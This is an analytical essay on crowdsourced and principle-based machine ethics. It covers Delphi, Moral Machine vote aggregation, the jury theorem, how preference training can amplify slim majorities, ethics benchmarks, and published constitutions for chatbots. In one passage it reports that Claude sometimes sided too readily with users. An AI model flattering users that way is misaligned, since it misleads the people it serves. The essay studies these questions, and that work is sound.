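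A model that gives "it's wrong" a probability of 0.55 accurately reflects a 55 to 45 split among 100 annotators, but the user never sees that probability. She sees only the most probable answer, "it's wrong", and would see the same answer if 99 of the annotators had agreed. The software could instead pick its answer at random in proportion to the annotators' answers, telling 55 users in 100 that it's wrong and the other 45 that it's okay. That would represent the annotators more faithfully, but hardly anyone wants moral advice picked at random.

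Picking the most common answer can even misrepresent the majority view. If 30 annotators write "it's wrong", 25 write "it's bad" and 45 write "it's okay", the most common answer is "it's okay", although most of them disapprove. Delphi reduces this risk by sorting actions into three broad classes as well as supplying a phrase. Most rules in the Norm Bank have only one annotator, so Delphi estimates its probability for a new case from similar cases. That estimate may differ noticeably from how people would split.

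In the example, 55 annotators called the act wrong, which is a descriptive fact, and the model's 0.55 is a forecast of such facts. The software then drops the number and displays "it's wrong", and the user concludes that reading the messages was wrong. Dropping the number adds no evidence about right and wrong, so the user's conclusion needs a further premise, such as that what most of these annotators call wrong is probably wrong.

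Delphi's makers could reply that they never asserted this premise. In the first version of their preprint, they called Delphi "the first unified model of descriptive ethics". Talat and colleagues answer, as they did to the website's disclaimer, that issuing a moral judgement is prescriptive in any context. They also find pure description hard to reconcile with the preprint's mention of a "moral textbook" for teaching machines and its suggestion that Delphi can reason about equity and inclusion. A descriptive project, they say, would not need a textbook, and its makers would have to justify it by comparing it with surveys, ethnography and other established ways of finding out what people think.

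Talat and colleagues go too far in holding that the context makes no difference. "It's wrong" under the heading "What most crowdworkers would say" is a report of opinion, just as a historian can write that adultery was a sin in medieval France without condemning anybody. But the system has to show the heading, and preferably also how opinion was split. "About 55 in 100 American crowdworkers would call this wrong" is a descriptive claim that a user can accept or disregard. It also seems much less like an answer to her question, which may be why people who build such systems tend to omit this information.

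The distinction also affects how to view disagreement in the data. Jiang and colleagues consider the diversity of their annotators' judgements a strength. Talat and colleagues agree that diversity is a strength in a description of what people think, but argue that a source of moral norms with the same diversity would contradict itself. This criticism seems unfair, since a committee can sensibly collect conflicting opinions before it decides. But a committee then weighs the reasons behind those opinions, while Delphi's training depends only on how often each one occurs.

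### The weight of an ox

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at a cattle show to guess the weight of an ox. Some people guessed too high and others too low, but the errors mostly cancelled, so the average was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues think that crowdsourcing works for tasks like this one, but that extending it to morality is a category error, meaning it treats morality as a kind of thing it is not. They say moral questions don't have a single answer that anyone can check, like the weight of an ox.

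They might mean that moral questions have no right answers, but that would be hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They point out that anti-Roma prejudice is widespread in Europe, and the majority view in some places, and that a model trained on crowdsourced judgements could inherit it. They also say they believe such discrimination is unethical. If so, the majority in those places is wrong by some standard other than its own opinion.

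The comparison with guessing an ox's weight is more convincing if it means that moral judgement has no equivalent of scales. If everyone at the cattle show had been used to a heavier breed, all the guesses would have been too high, and so would their average, but weighing the ox would have shown this. When a crowd's moral judgements all err in the same direction, no agreed instrument would reveal the error.

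Talat and colleagues also say that an average favours the status quo. They quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem so absurd in the next that people struggle to imagine how anyone held it. They see no reason to expect later generations to be kinder to our beliefs. Many moral beliefs have lasted very well, including those against theft and betrayal, but the average does not show which of today's beliefs will last.

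Showing only the top answer makes this worse because it hides gradual changes in opinion. If support for a reform grows from 5% to 49% over a generation, a machine retrained every year gives the same verdict throughout, then reverses it when support passes half. Regular polls would show support growing over that time.

### When majorities find the truth

The missing premise might still be defensible. Suppose moral realism is true, meaning that some facts about right and wrong don't depend on what anyone thinks. If ordinary people are at all sensitive to these facts, a crowd might find them more reliably than any of its members does. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a result in 1785 that makes this idea precise.

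His jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and the voters' errors are independent of one another. For 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of this is

Σ C(101, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 101. If each voter is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin, the result is about 84%. If each is right 45% of the time, it is about 16%.

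| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A large crowd is therefore a very good guide if its members are even slightly better than chance, and a very bad one if they are slightly worse. The theorem can't be used to find out which is true. There is good reason to think people do better than chance on everyday conduct, because they regularly experience being lied to or woken at five in the morning. There is much less reason to think so when most of the crowd gains from a practice and a minority suffers from it.

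Independence is also doubtful. If all 101 voters took their view from the same preacher or newspaper, their majority would be right no more often than that preacher or newspaper. Delphi's annotators were mostly white Americans of one period, and those who wrote the Social Chemistry rules worked from the same instructions. They surely differed in many ways, but a prejudice they all grew up with would not cancel out. Mill's universal beliefs are the extreme case, because everybody makes the same mistake.

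A crowd's competence can also vary with the topic. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, because those touch a shared prejudice. Individually, they are right 75% of the time. A majority vote among 101 of them would be right on almost all of the first group and almost none of the second, or about 90% overall. A developer who looked only at the overall score would see an improvement and miss that voting had removed nearly all the correct dissent on the questions affected by prejudice.

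If moral realism is true, a crowd's judgements could approach a moral fact as the fairgoers' guesses approached the ox's weight, so the comparison is not simply a category error. But the argument depends on evidence that the crowd's members are competent and judge independently on the kind of question at issue, and their votes cannot provide that evidence.

### Three people and a missed concert

Majority opinion has another defect, whether or not there are moral facts. Suppose Leo told his sister he would "try to make it" to her concert, then stayed at home because he was tired. Ana, Ben and Cara are judging his conduct, and all agree that he wronged her if and only if he had made a promise and had no good excuse for breaking it.

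| | Did he promise? | Did he lack a good excuse? | Did he wrong her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ana, Ben and Cara each hold consistent views, but their majority verdicts contradict one another. By two votes to one, he promised; by two votes to one, he had no excuse; and by two votes to one, he did nothing wrong. Philosophers and legal theorists call this the discursive dilemma, and it is a problem for real courts with several judges. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved, roughly, that no procedure for combining views can guarantee a consistent collective set if it accepts every consistent set of individual views and treats all the people and all the propositions alike.

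The group can avoid this by giving up some of that even-handedness. It could vote on the promise and the excuse and then deduce that Leo wronged his sister, or it could vote only on the final question and clear him. The verdict depends on the procedure even though the three people's opinions stay the same, so somebody has to choose the procedure before anyone can say what "the crowd" thinks of Leo.

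The choice matters a great deal in large groups whose members are each only slightly better than chance. Suppose Leo did promise and had no excuse, and that 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right about either point, independently. Separate majority votes on the two points would both be right about 71% of the time (0.84 × 0.84). But each person accepts both points, and so concludes that Leo did wrong, only about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). A majority vote on whether he did wrong would therefore almost always give the wrong answer.

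Delphi's training involves neither procedure. Its examples are separate judgements, mostly with no record of how they relate to each other, and the model learns what people tend to say about each. A user who asked separately about the promise, the excuse and the wrong could get the three answers in the bottom row of the table, a combination that no one in the crowd holds.

### A car that takes a vote

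The most explicit proposal for turning opinions into decisions comes from Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They accept that philosophers have not agreed on the true principles of ethics, and they propose to automate moral decisions without them, by aggregation, which means turning many people's judgements into one. Their test case is a driverless car whose brakes have failed. They used 18.3 million choices made by 1.3 million players of the Moral Machine, and their method has four steps:

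1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The system describes each outcome with 23 features, such as how many people of various types are involved, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
2. For each voter, the system learns a weight for every feature. The probability that she prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is then Φ(**β** · (*x* − *z*)), where **β** is her list of weights and Φ is a standard statistical curve that turns any number into a probability.
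3. The system averages all the voters' weights into a single list. A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million separate models.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, it scores each available outcome with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

The car would do this only after every technical means of avoiding the harm, and every relevant law, had failed to settle the matter.

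Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, so engineers could influence the result by choosing the rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this problem largely disappears within their model of preferences. Any rule that treats the options alike and never penalizes an option for gaining support will count the option with the highest average score as a winner. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. A follow-up, *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), likewise finds many suitable rules in this setting, though only a few in the classical theory of voting. However, this agreement depends on assumptions about how preferences work, which one could reject.

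The system's averaged model picks the same winner as a vote among the 1.3 million individual models between 95.1% and 98.2% of the time, depending on how many outcomes the car has to choose from. This reported accuracy does not measure how often the car does the right thing, or even what the public wants. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the actual players would have voted on those dilemmas. In a simulation with invented voters, whose preferences they did know, learning from 30 comparisons per voter gave the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons gave it 92.4% of the time. The real players had made about 14 comparisons each. The researchers say later work can ease this shortage by assuming that different voters' weights have something in common.

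The averaging also favours people who answer consistently. Suppose two voters would each choose outcome X about 58% of the time if asked repeatedly, and a third would choose Y about 84% of the time. On average, X gets 44% of their choices, so the car takes Y, although two of the three voters lean towards X. This is a decision about fairness that most passengers would never know anyone had made, though one could defend it because a firm view perhaps deserves more weight than a wavering one.

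Noothigattu and colleagues notice a similar mistake in other people's work on a system for matching kidney donors to patients. Its designers asked 289 Mechanical Turk workers to compare types of patient and used the resulting weights to break ties. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. The probability describes only people's choices, and no one in the survey made the normative claim about worth.

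### Why follow the public at all

Noothigattu and colleagues admit that players may have been poorly informed or may not have thought for long, but believe that much of this noise cancels out. They also cite an earlier paper by Vincent Conitzer and others, which suggests that combining many people's views could produce a morally better system than any one person's, since "idiosyncratic" mistakes would cancel out. The jury theorem supports this for idiosyncratic mistakes, but combining views does not remove mistakes that people share.

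A better argument for their proposal does not require the public to be right. If the public does not decide what the car does, a few engineers and executives will, and they may have interests of their own. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) firmly oppose crowdsourced ethics, but they describe this danger in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*. Customers may not want to buy a car that would sacrifice them to save five pedestrians, so a manufacturer has a commercial reason to protect the passenger whatever morality requires. Following public opinion would limit manufacturers' power. Democracies count votes for much the same reason, and few people think an election result is legitimate only if the winner was the best candidate.

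This argument does supply a normative premise, that people are entitled to have their collective view followed on some questions. It works best where the voters know what they are deciding and have a stake in it. Some of the same researchers worked on such a case with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who compared possible destinations for a donation. They were well informed and, by the researchers' account, answered with great care.

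The Moral Machine is a weaker case. Its creators set out to learn how people think about such dilemmas, and the idea of automating decisions came later, so players did not know they were voting on how a car should behave. The designers also kept considerable power because they chose the features, including a victim's sex, fitness and occupation, and voters could give weight only to those features. Most democracies also use rights to protect minorities from majorities, and averaging voters' weights does not provide that protection. The requirement that the law comes first partly answers this, but only if the law already covers the matter.

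The argument barely applies to Delphi. The people of a city have some claim to decide together how its cars should behave, because the problem is shared. But whether a woman may break a promise to her friend is not a public decision, and no one authorised a group of crowdworkers to make it for her. If their opinion matters to her, it must be because they are likely to be right, which brings back the difficulties about competence.

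### Etienne and LaCroix

In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the philosopher Hubert Etienne goes much further and calls theories of this kind a great danger to democracies. Rigley (2022) summarises Etienne's reasons. The Moral Machine's players were disproportionately interested in technology, and nobody can check that their clicks express what they sincerely think is right. They reacted to the dilemmas without reasoning about them. The game also invited them to choose by age, sex and social status, which Etienne considers morally irrelevant. He adds that people settle such questions among themselves by reasoning and debate, not by voting.

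In a line that Rigley quotes, Etienne says that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge." This is true about reasons, since a million clicks contain no argument. As a claim about accuracy, it needs more support, because Condorcet showed that votes from people who know very little can add up to a reliable answer. Etienne must also claim that the players were no better than chance or that they shared the same errors, which is quite plausible on questions of social status.

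Rigley thinks the distinction between descriptive and normative ethics is the strongest part of his case, and is less persuaded by his opposition to any moral decision-making in vehicles. *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* makes the related complaint that the survey has little to do with ethics and amounts to market research on whether the public will accept a dangerous technology.

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects specifically to the use of dilemmas. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. Most people would do that but would not push anyone in the footbridge dilemma, and philosophers use the problem to ask what could explain the difference, not to find out what to do about trolleys. Philippa Foot, who introduced the problem in 1967, was writing about abortion,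 and trolleys were useful partly because readers had no settled opinions about them. LaCroix thinks such a case shows at most that if you have these intuitions, a certain principle may explain them. He calls it a category mistake to score machines against people's answers, because dilemmas "have no right answer by design".

That last claim seems too strong. A dilemma is hard by design, but hard questions can have answers, and a utilitarian would say that the footbridge case has one. LaCroix grants that we could test machines on dilemmas if we knew utilitarianism to be correct. It would be better to say that the tests are premature, because they require answers to the questions that dilemmas are meant to investigate. The objection also has little force against most of the Norm Bank, which concerns everyday matters such as blenders and birthday parties rather than dilemmas.

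LaCroix also notes that what began as a description of people's preferences became a proposal for how cars should act. He writes that members of the survey team made this proposal a month after publishing the survey, but the proposal came first. Noothigattu and colleagues published their conference version in April 2018 and describe it as the first publication to use the data. The error does not affect his point, because they say the website's original purpose was to understand people.

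LaCroix anticipates a reply from someone who thinks there are no moral facts. On that view, what people find acceptable is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure, so a survey is the right tool. LaCroix accepts this but says it doesn't answer his complaint that researchers measure opinion and then present the result as ethics.

### What happens to the other 45

General-purpose language models can have a version of the same problem, because one common way of training chatbots also starts by showing people pairs of replies and asking which is better. Developers then fit a score to each reply, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. In the standard formula, the difference is the logarithm of the odds. If 55 raters in 100 prefer a reply that condemns the woman who read her husband's messages, and 45 prefer one that excuses her,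 the scores differ by ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

This is still a description of the raters. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous behaviour. In the idealised mathematics, this multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(0.20/*b*), where *b* is the strength of the penalty. If the two replies were equally likely at first, the chatbot condemns her about 88% of the time when *b* is 0.1 and about 98% of the time when *b* is 0.05. A slim majority among the raters has become near-unanimity in the chatbot's replies, though nobody decided that the minority was wrong.

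Real training is messier than this, and developers combine it with other methods. The result also depends on which replies raters can choose from. If they like a reply that explains that people disagree about the case and why, the same process makes that reply more common. A chatbot has room for such an answer, unlike Delphi, which replied in only a few words. So the method can preserve disagreement if raters reward replies that describe it, though a rater in a hurry may well prefer the reply that agrees with her.

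### Whether a test could show that a machine is ethical

Developers usually measure progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test items together with a rule for scoring a system's answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can show that an AI system is ethical, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A benchmark needs a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare with the system's.
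2. For ethics, there are correct answers only if moral realism is true.
3. Philosophers dispute moral realism, so researchers are not entitled to take it for granted.
4. If moral realism is false, there is nothing for an ethics benchmark to measure.
5. If it is true, a benchmark still cannot cover the endless variety of rare situations that a system will meet in the world, and in ethics the rare failures can be the catastrophic ones.

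They consider the objection that one can train a program to recognise pictures of unicorns although unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures are real and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. A benchmark could similarly measure agreement with social conventions, but then its makers should call it a benchmark of conventions and specify whose. They worry in particular that a carmaker whose system scored well on the Moral Machine data could advertise its cars as more ethical than a rival's, although it had shown only that its cars' choices more often matched those of the people who had played the game.

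The second premise is the weakest. Many philosophers who reject moral realism still think that some moral judgements are better than others, for instance because they are better informed or more consistent. Some of them call the sentence "torturing a cat for fun is wrong" true, and mean little more by this than that torturing a cat for fun is wrong. Philosophers who reject realism but still rank moral judgements could mark a machine's answers as they mark their students' essays, though they would have to defend their marking scheme, as a realist would.

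LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because values are always somebody's and the word prompts people to ask whose. This would make labels more accurate. They recognise that developers would still have to choose which values to build in. That choice is as normative as the one it replaces.

The point about rare situations applies to all tests. A driving test does not cover everything that can happen on a road, but people still have good reason to require one. No score can guarantee that a system will behave well in cases nobody thought to include. However, a test can show that a system is bad without assuming moral realism or covering every case. One answer from Delphi, that genocide was acceptable if it created jobs, was enough to show this.

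## Written principles, public input, or no moral judgement in machines at all

Delphi's makers tried to prevent errors like its answer about genocide by adding moral principles to what it had learned from the crowd. Chatbot companies write their own principles, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked the public for help with them. Talat and colleagues would rather that nobody built machines to make moral judgements. Each approach avoids some of the objections to raw crowd labels but remains open to others.

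### Working from both ends

Jiang and colleagues take their remedy for the crowd's shared prejudices from a later work, *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls argues that moral theory has to "work from both ends". A person starts with judgements about particular cases and some general principles, and when the two conflict, revises whichever seems less secure. Suppose a manager believes that jobs should go to the best candidate, but sees nothing wrong with having hired his nephew. He may decide that the principle is too strict for a small family firm, or admit that he was partial. Once no such conflicts remain, he has reached what Rawls calls reflective equilibrium.

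This method allows a principle to overturn a judgement that nearly everyone shares, which counting judgements can never do. But it does not guarantee a good result. A bigot whose principles and judgements are fully consistent has no conflicts to resolve, and two careful people may reach different views. Rawls's defenders reply that a person must also consider rival theories and the arguments for them, which makes bigotry harder to sustain, though not impossible.

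Delphi relies only on crowdworkers' judgements, not on written principles. To find out how much prejudice it had absorbed, Jiang and colleagues needed a separate standard, and they chose the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. They wrote 38 templates based on it, such as "[people] have the right to own property", and filled each with 213 descriptions of people, including "women", "homeless people" and "people from North Korea", to produce 8,094 statements. They assumed that everybody has all of these rights, so they counted any disagreement by Delphi as a sign of bias.

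Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. It made no errors when people were described by gender or sexual orientation, but failed about 6% of the time when they were described by wealth and class, and did worst on poor and homeless people. It also denied some rights to rich and beautiful people, though less often.

When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failure rate fell to 0.2%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. But the original wording was ambiguous. Someone who denies that North Koreans have a right to free speech may be describing their government, not approving of it. One of the templates even stated that a group "are held in slavery and servitude", which is a factual claim. Some of the 1.3% may therefore have been accurate descriptions that the audit marked as moral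 errors. The ambiguity would not explain why Delphi still rejected some rights of homeless people when the statement said "should".

The audit is also narrow, since a system could agree that poor people have the right to own property and still judge a poor man's conduct more harshly than a rich man's.

### Delphi+ and the constraint solver

The team first tried to correct Delphi by collecting more data on the subjects where it did badly. They selected 78,131 queries that visitors had typed into the website, most of them about gender, race, religion, nationality and other social identities. At least three crowdworkers reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The team then trained a model called Delphi+ on the enlarged dataset. It failed 0.7% of the human rights statements in their original wording and 0.1% when they were reworded with "should".

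This roughly halves the errors, but it is not much of a step towards reflective equilibrium, because the researchers decided which questions needed more attention and crowdworkers still supplied the answers. Showing the crowdworkers Delphi's answer first may also have made them more likely to accept it. The improvement suggests that some of Delphi's apparent prejudice came from too few training examples about certain groups. More data from a similar crowd could fix that, but not a prejudice that most of the crowd held.

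The second correction, a hybrid system, does bring in principles. The team took ten of them from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to set out the moral system that thoughtful people use in everyday life. They include rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. Given a situation, the hybrid system works as follows:

1. It splits the description into parts and has GPT-3 write paraphrases of the whole.
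2. It asks Delphi for a verdict on the original, the paraphrases and the parts.
3. Another language model infers likely causes and effects of the event. The system counts terms in these that relate to Gert's principles, and simple rules turn the counts into further verdicts.
4. It marks pairs of verdicts that contradict each other.
5. A constraint solver, a program that searches for the best combination under given conditions, decides which verdicts to keep.
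6. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides the answer.

The solver makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ *xᵢⱼ*

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if the solver keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it drops it, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that verdict. For each contradictory pair, *xᵢⱼ* is 1 if the solver drops at least one of the two and 0 if it keeps both. The solver therefore gains points for keeping verdicts and for removing contradictions. Jiang and colleagues give the verdicts for "mass genocide for greater good":

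| Verdict on | Source | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original query | Delphi | Neutral | 3 |
| "Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" | Delphi | Negative | 3 |
| "Mass genocide in the name of the greater good" | Delphi | Negative | 3 |
| "Mass genocide" | Delphi | Negative | 1 |
| "Achieve a greater good" | Delphi | Positive | 1 |
| Killing, impartiality and the overall moral tone of the event, with two versions of each | Rules | All negative | 1 each |

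If the neutral verdict contradicts all nine negative ones, dropping it loses 3 points and gains 9. The solver therefore drops it, and the final answer is negative.

The same result could have been reached without the moral rules. Delphi condemned genocide under both paraphrases, so its original answer depended on a small difference in wording, and taking the majority answer across the three wordings would have corrected it. A majority vote over all eleven verdicts would also have been negative. The rules would matter more if Delphi made the same mistake however the question was worded.

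The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of morally charged queries that had been difficult for Delphi, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. For each difficult query, the team treated the majority view of five annotators as the correct answer, even though the principles were meant to correct the crowd's judgements. If a principle had led the hybrid to rightly reject a prejudice that most of the annotators shared, its answer would have been counted as an error.

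Unlike Delphi, the hybrid lets people trace a verdict to its sources and alter a rule that seems wrong. However, it brings back the difficulties that led the team to avoid principles at first. Somebody has to choose the rules, and Jiang and colleagues say that their use of Gert's is not an endorsement. Somebody also has to set the weights. The team chose 3 and 1 because these worked well on their development data, so how far a rule against killing can outweigh the crowd depends on a number tuned for accuracy. In reflective equilibrium, by contrast, a person would need a reason to prefer the principle or the judgement.

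### Raters and constitutions

For chatbots, the closest equivalent of Delphi's crowd is the people who rate replies during training. OpenAI reported in a 2022 paper that it had hired about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and any two of them agreed on which reply was better about 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that they were fitting the model to the preferences of these particular people, who were following the researchers' instructions.

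Such raters can be criticised, like Delphi's crowdworkers, for being few and unrepresentative. Their moral influence is also harder to see. The Norm Bank labels its items as moral judgements, but a rater who prefers a reply because it is clear and friendly also rewards whatever moral view it contains.

In 2022, Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI, a training method that relies less on human raters. The company's researchers wrote a list of principles. The model drafted a reply, criticised the draft against one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewrites. The model then used the same principles to compare pairs of replies, and its choices replaced human ratings of which reply was less harmful.

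The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is much longer, and most of it explains the company's reasons instead of listing rules. Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as open, to remain uncertain between moral theories instead of adopting one, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. This is close to reflective equilibrium, with the model making the adjustments. On divisive political and social issues, where informed people disagree because their values differ, Claude should by default explain the positions and keep its opinion to itself. Anthropic adds that Claude should not pretend the two sides are balanced when the evidence is clear.

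OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and has revised several times. Its default on contested topics is an objective point of view. The model should describe the significant positions fairly, give them attention in proportion to their support and the evidence for them, and not steer the user towards any one.

Written principles avoid the charge of haste, since the people who write them can take months and revise them in response to criticism. Anyone who objects to a principle also knows which company to complain to. But the writers work for the company that sells the product, and they are no more representative than 40 contractors. Publishing a principle also does not ensure that the model follows it. Anthropic's own figures, for example, show that Claude sometimes sided too readily with the user, which the company did not want.

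Written principles do not remove the influence of popular opinion. A model interprets a principle against "harmful" or "unfair" replies using what it learned about how people use these words in an enormous quantity of ordinary text. If most of those writers failed to notice a kind of unfairness, the model could follow the principle as it learned it and still miss that unfairness.

### Asking the public

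Companies can answer the complaint about who writes the principles by letting other people write them. In 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants were chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote for or against short statements and can add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

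Polis grouped participants who voted alike, which produced two main groups. The researchers kept statements with broad support in both groups, merged overlapping ones and rewrote the results as principles. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public placed more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

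The researchers then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics and showed similar political leanings. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. Anthropic later added a principle on disability to the constitution of its commercial models, but did not let the public write the whole document.

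In 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible replies to sensitive questions and explain their rankings, which it compared with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others.

These exercises have a better claim to legitimacy than the Moral Machine, because the participants knew that they were helping to decide how a machine should behave. Requiring support from both groups also protects a minority better than a simple average would, if the minority is large enough to form a group. However, statements on which the groups disagreed were dropped. Two of these concerned whether a chatbot should give priority to marginalised communities, and whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The method therefore settles the questions on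 which people already agree and leaves the others to the company or to the rest of the model's training, and both companies also kept the power to make the final decision.

Another response to disagreement is to let the machine represent several moral views. In 2024, Delphi co-author Taylor Sorensen and others described three ways to do this. The model can cover the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply, answer from whatever viewpoint the user specifies, or give answers that, over many runs, match how common each view is in a population.

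The first kind of reply would give the woman who read her husband's messages the case for and against her. It would be the most useful of the three if she wanted to think the matter through, and it would not present 55 people's opinion as everyone's. Someone would still have to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. If she can choose the viewpoint, she may choose one that excuses her. Matching proportions would suit a researcher who wanted to simulate a survey, but the verdict the woman received would depend on chance.

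Models seem able to answer from a chosen moral viewpoint, at least for the best-known theories. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 further examples for each of several moral frameworks, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and it predicted the frameworks' verdicts better than the comparison models did. A prediction of what a utilitarian would say is a descriptive claim, so it doesn't confuse description with prescription, and it leaves users to decide whether to accept utilitarianism.

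### Seat belts

Talat and colleagues think a machine should not make moral judgements, even if it represented every view fairly. Their phrase "unsafe at any accuracy" echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the American car industry. They compare AI safety to a seat belt, which prevents injuries without understanding ethics. Engineers can likewise give a machine safety features, or make it operate within moral guidelines, without making it reason about morality.

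Talat and colleagues contrast two possible futures. Delphi and the Moral Machine point towards one in which machines make moral decisions that people would otherwise make. Talat and colleagues prefer a future in which models mainly help people decide, and researchers work directly on known harms, such as the prejudices that models pick up from text. To address these harms, they recommend examining the models, the training and the data. They also want researchers to concentrate on present and near-future uses of the technology, and to stop assuming that it will one day need moral judgement of its own.

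The comparison works well where people can do the moral thinking in advance. Everyone in a car wants to survive a crash, and a seat belt that protects one passenger will protect the next. But a filter for hateful posts has to separate acceptable from unacceptable language in sentences nobody has seen before. Reducing prejudice in a model also requires a view about which associations are harmful. Talat and colleagues can reply that people would openly hold and defend that view instead of attributing it to a machine. That advantage concerns who makes the decision, and the filter still applies a moral distinction to each new post.

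### The dispute over artificial moral agents

Philosophers were having a similar argument about robots before Delphi appeared. An artificial moral agent here means a machine that reasons morally about a situation, beyond questions of safety, without human input at the time. It need not be conscious or responsible, so the term means much less than "moral agent" usually does. The best-known case against building such machines is van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They examine supporters' reasons, find none of them convincing, and conclude that commercial development should stop until supporters offer better ones.

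One reason given for building machines that make moral judgements is that they are inevitable, because robots increasingly work where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and alerts the operator, who decides what to do. If every device that might cause harm needed moral reasoning, they add, kettles and televisions would need it too.

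Supporters also say that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people. The critics reply that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where people use them. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. Some supporters argue that robots are becoming too complex for anyone to foresee what they will do. The critics point to AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program. Its designers often could not predict its next move, but this was harmless because it could only play Go.

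*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight researchers, who do not all agree. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, agrees that machines that reason explicitly about ethics are not inevitable, and he doubts that it is wise to use them in the real world. He studies them to learn what moral behaviour requires. He also thinks the call to stop commercial development is premature, because he knows of only a few laboratory prototypes. Susan and Michael Anderson, who build such systems, want people to keep making the decisions where the ethics is in dispute.

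Fabio Fossa answers the Corti example most directly. Corti has no moral role because a human operator still does the moral part of the job. If someone automated the whole emergency service, the machine would take on that part too. One can forbid such automation, ignore its moral side or design for it. Fossa prefers the last option for driverless cars, which may have to act faster than any passenger could.

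The Andersons object to reducing ethics to the avoidance of harm. A robot looking after a small child may have to push him over, hurting him a little, to stop him from running in front of a car. In Adam Poulsen's example of safety and ethics working together, an automatic wheelchair might let an impatient user take the controls, out of respect for his independence, but take them back if he is about to hit someone. Choosing the priorities in these cases means weighing independence against injury, which is a moral question, even though a critic could call both behaviours safety features with well-chosen priorities. The remaining dispute is whether the designer should settle that question beforehand or the machine should settle it case by case.

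Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend artificial moral agents more broadly, but reject blanket arguments on either side. They separate machines that handle moral problems in one area, such as medicine, from general-purpose ones. A simple example of the first kind is a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the lane with fewer. They think such a car could probably be built now, but leave open whether it should be. They answer the objection that people disagree about ethics by arguing that all plausible theories condemn killing for fun, and that medicine and war already have widely accepted rules.

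They also answer the objection that nobody can write morality down as a program. Nobody could write down how to play Go like an expert either, yet machines learned to do it, so a machine can acquire a skill that people can't spell out. But a Go program can learn from whether it won or lost, and a machine that learns morality has no such check.

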